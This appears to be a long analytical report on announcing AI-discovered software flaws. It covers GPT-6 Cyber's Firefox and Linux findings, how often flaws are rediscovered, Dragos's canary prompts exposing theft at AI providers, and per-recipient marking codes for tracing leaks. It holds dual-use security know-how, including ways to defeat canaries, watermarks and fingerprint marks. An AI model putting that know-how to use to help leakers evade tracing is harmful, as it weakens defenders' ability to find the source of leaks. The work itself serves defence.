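Press reports disagree on whether these flaws were still unpatched when OpenAI announced them. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a CyberScoop report that the software's owners had patched all of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla released fixes for "many" of the Firefox flaws, and NDTV reports only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes.

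For Firefox, Mozilla's records support the more cautious reports. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counted the credits in Mozilla's security notices and found nine for an OpenAI researcher in Firefox 158, released on 13 October, and 41 for OpenAI in Firefox 159, released two weeks later. GPT-6 Cyber may not have found all 50. OpenAI said Mozilla had fixed more than 60 findings, which could include fixes in a smaller update on 3 November. If all of those were among the 81, up to 20 flaws were still open on the day of the announcement.

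The claim that everything had a fix is clearly wrong for Linux. When OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis in October, the kernel's developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version and had patches waiting for another 43. By the announcement, OpenAI had sent them 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still preparing others. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out that these patches were proposals for the maintainers to assess. On 8 November the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which he called "lovely if true" (ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*), though a backlog would still remain.

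The claim that Brotli has been fixed is based on CyberScoop's report. Even if the report is correct, programs that include their own copy of the library need a separate update, as with cohttp.

OpenAI therefore named Linux while hundreds of flaws in it were probably still open. This may have told attackers little they didn't already know. In June OpenAI had named the Linux kernel among the systems in which its models were finding critical flaws, and the kernel is an obvious target anyway.

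### AISLE's test with small models

In April 2026, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a security company, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could also find the flaws Anthropic had announced. He gave eight models the relevant FreeBSD code, and all of them detected the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers set in training) at a time, far fewer than a leading model is thought to use. Another small open model worked out the main steps of the OpenBSD flaw. If such models can do this, attackers need Mythos less, and an announcement is more dangerous because many people can act on it.

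But Fort's team gave the models the faulty function, sometimes with a hint about what to consider. Critics objected that this removed most of the search, and Fort acknowledged that a real search starts with a whole program and no hints. When his team tested the models on the corrected FreeBSD code, most of them still reported a flaw. A model that reports flaws in safe code can't find a real one on its own, because it will also raise thousands of false alarms.

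The objection also shows how much a detailed announcement could help an attacker. If a program has 10,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones, the attacker gets about 2,000 false alarms. OpenAI's validation stage cost about $32 for each suspected flaw, so checking them all would cost roughly $64,000. If an announcement narrows the search to 200 functions, about 40 false alarms remain, and checking them costs less than $1,300.

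Anthropic's announcement of its unfixed findings did not narrow the search nearly that far. The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws that Fort tested had public fixes, so his team knew which function to use. His test is therefore closer to patch diffing than to a search prompted by an announcement. A fairer test would give a small model only the published description and the entire program as it was before the fix.

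In a later experiment that came closer to a real attack, researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, asked the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox using information available when each version came out. Thomas reports in *Firefox* that the model broke into six versions by combining several flaws, one of them previously unknown. This shows that within about seven months of the Mythos announcement, attackers could download a model capable of serious work on a well-defended browser. The result doesn't confirm Fort's claim about small models, because GLM 5.3 is among the strongest open-weight models.

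### How often two people find the same flaw

An attacker may also find an announced flaw without reading the announcement. Judging how much an announcement helps attackers therefore requires knowing how often two finders discover the same flaw independently.

Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and the flaws they used. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a secret stock of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It put the rate at 15% to 20% a year, and at 20% within 90 days for Android alone. RAND's exploits came from skilled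 people who sought flaws that would stay secret, which may explain some of the difference.

Overlap seems to be much more common among AI findings in 2026. At the end of OpenAI's kernel run, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes and another 299 were under public discussion, which together make up 38% of the total. The other 588 match the number that NDTV reports as previously unknown, so "unknown" probably means that nobody had fixed the flaw or discussed it publicly by then.

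Some of the flaws behind the 38% may have been public before the run began, so it is not a yearly rate. OpenAI may also have reported some of them after earlier searches. If all 166 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited were among the 360, the share that others found would fall to about 20%. The August findings could reduce that share further if the unnamed kernel was Linux. But the count leaves out flaws that somebody else had found and kept secret, so the real overlap could be higher.

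Other examples are smaller. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex flagged patterns matching four of six flaws that later received CVE numbers in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use. Before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six contestants who had planned to attack Firefox then withdrew. They may all have been relying on that flaw, although SiliconANGLE doesn't give their reasons. GPT-6 Cyber also found 30 Firefox issues that Mozilla already knew about and showed that they were more serious than people had thought.

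Frequent overlap weakens the argument for keeping quiet. If others will soon find a flaw anyway, silence buys little time for that flaw.

### Reasons to announce

Administrators can act on an announcement before the fixes arrive. OpenAI warned that on a Linux machine without the latest patches, a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account effectively has full control. A company that rents out shared servers can then isolate its customers from one another more strongly. A general warning might have led to the same response, but administrators could dismiss it much more easily than 948 working exploits.

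OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, and said it did so to be transparent with the public and the safety and security communities. Publishing also lets others check the results. OpenAI disclosed that in an early run, 20 of 200 supposedly successful exploits had used a different flaw from the assigned one, a mistake that other researchers can now look for in their own tests. Outside evaluations help too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the general model GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Developers can arrange such tests privately, but the public would then have to trust their account of the results.

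A visible threat also makes it easier to raise money for repairs. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports a $1 billion OpenAI initiative for people who protect critical infrastructure, and a promise of free computing power to find and patch open-source flaws. Maintainers need this help. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* quotes kernel developer Jakub Kicinski: "We are completely overwhelmed." He said this after AI had prompted a third to a half of the changes in one batch.

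Announcements also benefit the developer. TechRadar said the kernel report read like marketing for a model that OpenAI announced a day later. An announcement could still provide most of the public benefits if the developer withheld the costs of each stage and the comparison with contest prizes until more fixes were ready. But withholding those figures would also keep them from other defenders, who could use them to plan their own searches.

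### Separating the announcement from the trend

A rise in attacks after an announcement doesn't show that the announcement caused it, because models were improving anyway. The number of CVEs fixed per Linux release had risen from roughly 500 to more than 1,000 by version 7.0. That version came out on 12 April, five days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so nearly all the work on it was done before the announcement. The number passed 1,500 with version 7.2 in August, and the announcement may have added to the rise, but it can't have started it.

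Timing can also help show whether an announcement influenced rivals. OpenAI had the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in use by 22 June, 76 days after the Mythos announcement. Training a leading model normally takes longer, so OpenAI must have begun much of the work before it read Anthropic's results. Internal records of when a company moved staff and computers to cyber training would be better evidence. NDTV reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to distil its models, which means training another model on their answers. A jump in those attempts in the days after 5 November would suggest that that day's announcement had attracted them.

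Researchers could measure the effect on attackers by comparing products that an announcement names with similar ones that it doesn't. Anthropic could make a similar comparison using its own secret findings. Suppose outsiders independently report 10% of Anthropic's findings in the named projects in the 60 days before an announcement and 18% in the 60 days after, while the share in the unnamed projects rises from 8% to 13%. Both groups are getting more attention, so the best estimate of the announcement's effect is the difference between the two increases, or three percentage points.

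This comparison counts only people who report what they find. Attackers don't, but some have to test their exploits on real machines, so decoy servers could show whether attacks on the named products increase faster than attacks on the others. AI developers could also count how many users suddenly ask about a particular piece of code, but they would miss attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Those attackers would appear only in the decoy data, if they happened to attack a decoy.

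## Tracing a leak to its source: the Dragos experiment and per-recipient marks

A decoy server can record an attack, but it can't show where the attacker got the exploit. Amazon's decoy caught an attempt to exploit a PHP flaw four days before the fix, but Amazon could not tell whether a recipient had leaked it. A leak is easier to trace if the owner prepares the material before sharing it, for example by adding a canary, a unique planted item whose use shows that someone has read the material. From July to November 2026, the industrial security firm Dragos put canaries into about two million messages to AI services.

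### Two million prompts with planted secrets

HD Moore, the firm's chief research officer, wanted to know what happens to a prompt after it leaves the customer, which depends on the route it takes. An AI router such as OpenRouter gives customers one account for many models and passes each request to a company that runs the model. That company may pass the request on again. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and providers that ignored customers' settings for zero data retention.

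According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a one-time web link, a fake login and a working key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each of these secrets existed in only one prompt. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains that any use of a secret therefore proved that someone had read the prompt containing it, and that Dragos could look up the model and route it had chosen for that prompt.

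The table combines details from Under30CEO, Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* and Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

| Planted item | What happened to it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 AWS keys | Attackers stole them from one provider in late October and used some for tens of thousands of requests | Some within hours |
| Links in prompts marked for zero data retention | Somebody opened them | Several days |
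| One link | Somebody opened it from China, and several other devices followed | 24 days |
| Other links, each sent once | Somebody opened them | Months |
| One link | It turned up in a company's internal chat in China | Not stated |

The attackers who had the AWS keys searched for stored files and tried to give themselves more access. Under30CEO reports that none of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them. The earliest breach had begun in mid-July. In the Williams and Schulte cases, the owners took at least ten months to learn that they had lost anything, so a warning within hours would be a great improvement. But the warning comes only if the thief tries the bait, and someone who sells exploits to one careful buyer has no reason to test an AWS key.

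OpenRouter said the breach did not involve its own systems. It removed three providers, which neither it nor Dragos has named, and took 125 endpoints (addresses to which it sends requests) off its zero-data-retention list until they pass a check. It is also adopting its own canary tests to find out where its providers actually send requests.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) notes that attackers used some of the secrets despite the zero-retention setting. This could happen even if the provider obeyed the setting, since an intruder can copy each request as it arrives.

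### How far a canary narrows the search

When a canary is used, it identifies the route a prompt took, but several companies may have handled the prompt along that route. Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes from image requests and from error messages returned by systems further down the line. Hundreds of the routes included a system the researchers could not identify.

Comparing routes can narrow the search. Suppose a router sends some requests through reseller A to host X, others through reseller B to host X, and the rest through reseller A to host Y. If canaries from the first two routes appear but none from the third do, host X is the likely source. The comparison fails if two companies leak at the same time, or if a reseller changes hosts without disclosing it.

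The large number of prompts also helped expose thieves. Two million prompts over 2,000 routes would average 1,000 per route. If thieves on a route use one in 100 of the secrets they could read, a single canary has a 1% chance of exposing them, and 1,000 canaries are almost certain to. If they use one in 10,000, even 1,000 canaries expose them only about 10% of the time, so a route that triggers no alarm may still leak.

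An alarm doesn't always mean theft. A model with a browsing tool might open a link while answering, and a chat program might open one to show a preview. Neither explains a link that nobody opened for 24 days, though a company that kept the prompt to train its own model could have opened it. The use of a planted AWS key is much better evidence of hostile intent than an opened link.

### Bug reports in other companies' AI services

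The experiment matters for defender-only releases because recipients may also use other AI services. A maintainer who receives a report of an unfixed flaw might paste it into a cheap model to get a summary or a draft fix. If the request goes through one of the compromised hosts, the attackers get the finding, even if the maintainer and the finder have kept their own systems secure.

Dragos showed that attackers were copying prompts and searching them for passwords and keys. It did not test whether they also searched for bug reports. Keys are easy to find because they have a fixed format, but searching for words such as "buffer overflow" is almost as easy, and a thief who has saved the prompts can do it later. Using a stolen bug report also doesn't set off an alarm, so this kind of theft could have gone unnoticed for months.

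According to Techno-Science, the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Its results reveal little about the risk for a Glasswing member who sends requests directly to Anthropic. Dragos advises buying directly from a major developer for sensitive work, avoiding resellers with deep discounts, and planting one's own canaries. In a bug report, the canary could be a link to a "full crash log" that appears only in that report. If the link were opened, the owner would learn that the report had reached somebody, though a model told to summarise suspicious links without opening them would not trigger it.

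### The canary trap

If 50 firms receive the same report with the same link, an alarm can't show which of them leaked it. To identify the source, the owner can give each recipient a copy with slight differences, called per-recipient marks. This method is known as a canary trap.

Suppose a bug report has six places where either of two wordings would do. It might say "crashes" or "stops", or list two affected functions in either order. Writing 0 for the first wording and 1 for the second gives each copy a six-digit binary number, so there are 2⁶ = 64 different copies. Firm 37 gets copy 100101, which is 37 in binary. If the text of that copy appears on a forum, the report's owner reads off the six choices and looks up the firm. Glasswing would need eight such choices to give each of its 200 members a different copy, and Fairwind would need ten for its 650 partners.

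Companies have used this method on their own staff. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once traced a leak by putting either one or two spaces between the sentences of an email. Marks like these are easy to lose even by accident, because a web page normally shows two spaces as one.

If a leaker quotes only half of the report, only three marks may survive, and eight of the 64 copies share those three. Changing a single mark is worse, because with all 64 copies in use, the altered text exactly matches an innocent firm's copy. Using ten marks gives some protection. The owner can then make 72 copies, any two of which differ in at least three marks, so a leaked copy with one changed mark is still closer to the leaker's original than to any other copy.

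### What can carry a mark

| Material | Possible mark | What a leaker can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | Choice of words, order of a list | Have a model rewrite it |
| Exploit code | Names, filler values, order of independent steps | Rewrite the code, or build a new exploit from the idea |
| Access key | The key itself | Claim that somebody stole it |
| Text written by the model | A hidden pattern in its choice of words | Rewrite or translate it |
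| List of flaws | A false entry that only one recipient gets | Test every entry and drop those that fail |

Most of these marks depend on the form of the material, so a leaker can avoid them by passing on only the idea. An employee can leak a finding by telling a buyer which function to examine, and that one sentence contains nothing to trace. A buyer with a capable model may no longer need the original exploit code, which could have carried marks.

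An access key is the hardest mark to remove because it stops working if anyone changes it. But it identifies only the key's owner, who may not be the person who used it. In the Discord case, the account would have led Anthropic to a contractor's employee, and perhaps no further.

Text from a model can carry an invisible mark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into two groups at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them, the "green" group. A developer could use a different key for each customer and then try all the keys on a leaked text. With the wrong key, about half of the words will be green. The chance that an innocent customer's key would make at least 140 of 200 words green is roughly one in 100 million.

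A short text provides much weaker evidence. If 35 of 50 words are green, the share is again 70%, but an innocent customer's key would mark at least that many words green about 0.3% of the time. With 49 innocent customers, the chance that at least one of their keys does so is about 15%. The mark also works poorly in program code, where the model often has only one correct next word to choose.

Even a model's weights can contain a canary. NVIDIA describes how to plant one in a Pickle file, a common format for storing models. Pickle files can run code when opened, so the canary can make a stolen copy contact the model's owner. A thief can defeat it by opening the file on a computer without an internet connection or by converting the weights to a format that holds only numbers.

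A false entry in a bug list is different because the mark is the invented flaw itself, which remains however often the list is rewritten. Suppose firm 12's list contains an invented flaw in how a server reads one rare type of request. If a decoy server then receives exactly those requests, somebody has seen firm 12's list. A careful leaker would test the list first. OpenAI's kernel search cost about $32 for each suspected flaw it tried to trigger, so checking 200 entries would cost around $6,400. A failed test doesn't prove that an entry is false, but a leaker with plenty of other flaws can discard it anyway.

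The owner can also trace a leak without lying by giving each firm a different selection of real flaws. If attackers exploit three flaws and only firm 12 received all three, that firm becomes the main suspect. This works best where firms need different findings anyway, because otherwise the owner has to delay warning some of them in order to run the test.

### When recipients compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can see every place where they differ. If firm 37 has the marks 100101 and firm 22 has 010110, their copies differ at the first, second, fifth and sixth marks, and agree on 0 at the third and 1 at the fourth. By choosing at random between their two marks at each difference, they can produce 16 versions, 14 of which match the marks assigned to other firms. An owner who trusted the six marks would then accuse an innocent firm seven times out of eight.

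This doesn't require two dishonest companies. An intruder at a contractor that works for both firms may find both copies on one computer.

In *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998), Dan Boneh and James Shaw assumed that colluders can't find a mark where all their copies agree. In the example, the 0 and the 1 in the middle would survive. They proved that no code can identify a colluder with certainty if there are at least three recipients and two may collude, but that a long enough code can make the chance of an error as small as the owner likes.

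In one of their constructions, if there are four recipients, the owner divides the marks into three equal blocks and scatters them through the document in a secret order.

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 1 | all 1 | all 1 |
| B | all 0 | all 1 | all 1 |
| C | all 0 | all 0 | all 1 |
| D | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

Only B has different choices in blocks 1 and 2. Without B's copy, the other three can't tell which marks belong to which of these two blocks, so any changes they make will affect both about equally. If the leaked copy has far more 1s in block 2 than in block 1, B almost certainly took part. In the same way, a difference between blocks 2 and 3 implicates C. Only A could have supplied a 1 in block 1, and only D could have supplied a 0 in block 3. Longer blocks make a difference less likely to arise by chance.

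Boneh and Shaw also built shorter codes for large groups with few colluders, but the length of these codes grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders. Gábor Tardos reduced this to the square in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

In Tardos's code, the owner secretly picks a probability p for each mark, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. When a copy leaks, the owner checks the marks where the leaked copy has a 1. For each of these marks, a recipient who also has a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)) points. If p is 0.1, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. Sharing a rare 1 with the leaked copy is therefore much more suspicious than sharing a common one. An innocent recipient's score averages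 zero, while the colluders' combined score rises with the length of the code. The owner accuses anyone whose score passes a set limit.

The length that Tardos gave is:

m = 100 c² ln(1/e)

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code must resist, and e is the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. For two colluders and e = 0.001, the length is 100 × 4 × 6.9, or about 2,800 marks. The code would then identify neither colluder at most about 3% of the time. To limit the chance of accusing any innocent firm among 50 to 0.001, the owner must make e 50 times smaller, which raises the length to more than 4,300 marks.

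A 500-word bug report might have 20 or 30 places where two wordings are equally good. Later researchers found much shorter codes than Tardos's. Thijs Laarhoven and Benne de Weger, for instance, cut the length by about 95% when there are many colluders. The saving is smaller for two colluders, but even a 95% cut would leave 140 marks. A shared collection of 200 reports could hold thousands of marks, but a leaker might pass on only one report. These codes suit films and other large files better, since a film has thousands of frames to mark and a pirate wants to copy nearly all of them.

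### Fifty firms and one exploit

Often the owner has no leaked document to examine. Suppose a developer tells 50 firms about a flaw, and within six months, before the fix, somebody exploits it. The estimate from Microsoft's programme put the chance of a leak among 50 firms in that time at about 4%. Assume that any leak leads to an attack, and let r be the chance that an attacker finds and exploits the flaw independently in the same six months. The chance of an attack is then 1 − 0.96 × (1 − r), and the chance that a leak had occurred, given that there was an attack, is:

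0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.96 × (1 − r))

| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently | Chance that there was a leak, given the attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 40% | 9% |

The studies of rediscovery described earlier don't establish a single value of r, and they count everyone who finds a flaw, not only attackers. But rediscovery is probably becoming more common as models improve, so an attack during a defender-only window is becoming weaker evidence of a leak. The same uncertainty applies to whether a Microsoft partner leaked the SharePoint flaws.

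Even if a leak were certain, each of the 50 firms would have only a 2% chance of being the source. Per-recipient marks can help identify the source, but six are too few. Suppose each firm received a proof of concept with six marks in its code, and r is 5%. Out of 100,000 such periods, about 4,000 have a leak, 80 from each firm, and another 4,800 have only an independent attack. Suppose also that the attackers' code matches firm 17's copy.

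If firm 17's marks survive 90% of the time, leaks from firm 17 account for 72 cases that match its copy. An independent attacker also has to make the six choices, and will match firm 17's copy on all six by chance in one case out of 64, which adds 75 cases. Leaks from other firms whose marks somebody scrambled add about six more. The chance that firm 17 was the source is therefore 72 out of 153, or 47%.

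Six marks are enough to give 50 firms different copies, but that uses 50 of the 64 possible combinations, so about 78% of independently developed exploits will match some firm by chance. Twelve marks give 4,096 combinations. Coincidental matches with firm 17 then fall from 75 to about one, and the chance that it was the source of the leak rises to 98%.

A single random 20-digit number in the code would be even stronger evidence, since nobody would write the same one by chance, but it is also the first thing a leaker would delete. A natural-looking order of steps is harder to notice, though each such choice adds little evidence.

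### The risk of accusing the wrong firm

A mark identifies which recipient's copy leaked, but someone else may have leaked it. In 2004, investigators traced pirated films to marked tapes that the American film academy had sent to the actor Carmine Caridi for its awards vote. He had given the tapes to a friend, who copied them. The academy expelled Caridi for passing them on, but a firm whose contractor lost a report to an intruder may have broken no rule.

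Expelling a recipient also leaves flaws unfixed. On the earlier rough figures, an average Glasswing partner would fix about 20 serious flaws, and its customers would suffer if it lost access. With a 47% chance of guilt, the expelled recipient would more likely than not be innocent. Trenchant, for example, settled on a suspect too early and dismissed a developer while the real thief supervised the inquiry.

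A better response to a doubtful match is to send firm 17 another notice, about a minor flaw, with six new marks. If that notice also leaks and all the new marks match, the owner has evidence from 12 marks. Meanwhile, the owner should stop sending the firm anything dangerous, which it can justify as a precaution without accusing the firm. This approach can be slow, because a patient leaker may not pass on the next notice.

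Marks can also damage the advice that contains them. A small change from "versions before 4.2" to "versions up to 4.2" changes whether the advice covers an administrator who runs version 4.2. The owner should therefore switch only between correct wordings, which further reduces the number of available marks. False entries are worse, because a maintainer who already has too many real reports might lose a day to an invented flaw.

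Secret differences may also discourage honest recipients from working together. Two hospitals' security teams might compare their notices to check their understanding, then wonder which version is wrong. If they learn the reason, they may share less with each other and trust the next warning less. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing that every copy is marked, without saying where. Recipients would then know why their copies have small differences, and the announcement might deter some leaks, but it would also prompt a determined leaker to rewrite everything.

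Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have not publicly described any use of per-recipient marks in MAPP, Glasswing or Daybreak. The closest thing to a mark in Microsoft's programme was accidental. Luigi Auriemma recognised his own data in the Remote Desktop code that leaked in 2012, which indicated the path the code had taken but could not identify a particular partner if all of them had received the same file. Microsoft has not explained how it identified Hangzhou DPTech. In August 2025 it told Reuters that it took steps "both known and confidential" to prevent partners from misusing the programme. The confidential steps could include marks, since an owner who relies on them to catch leakers has good reason to keep them secret.
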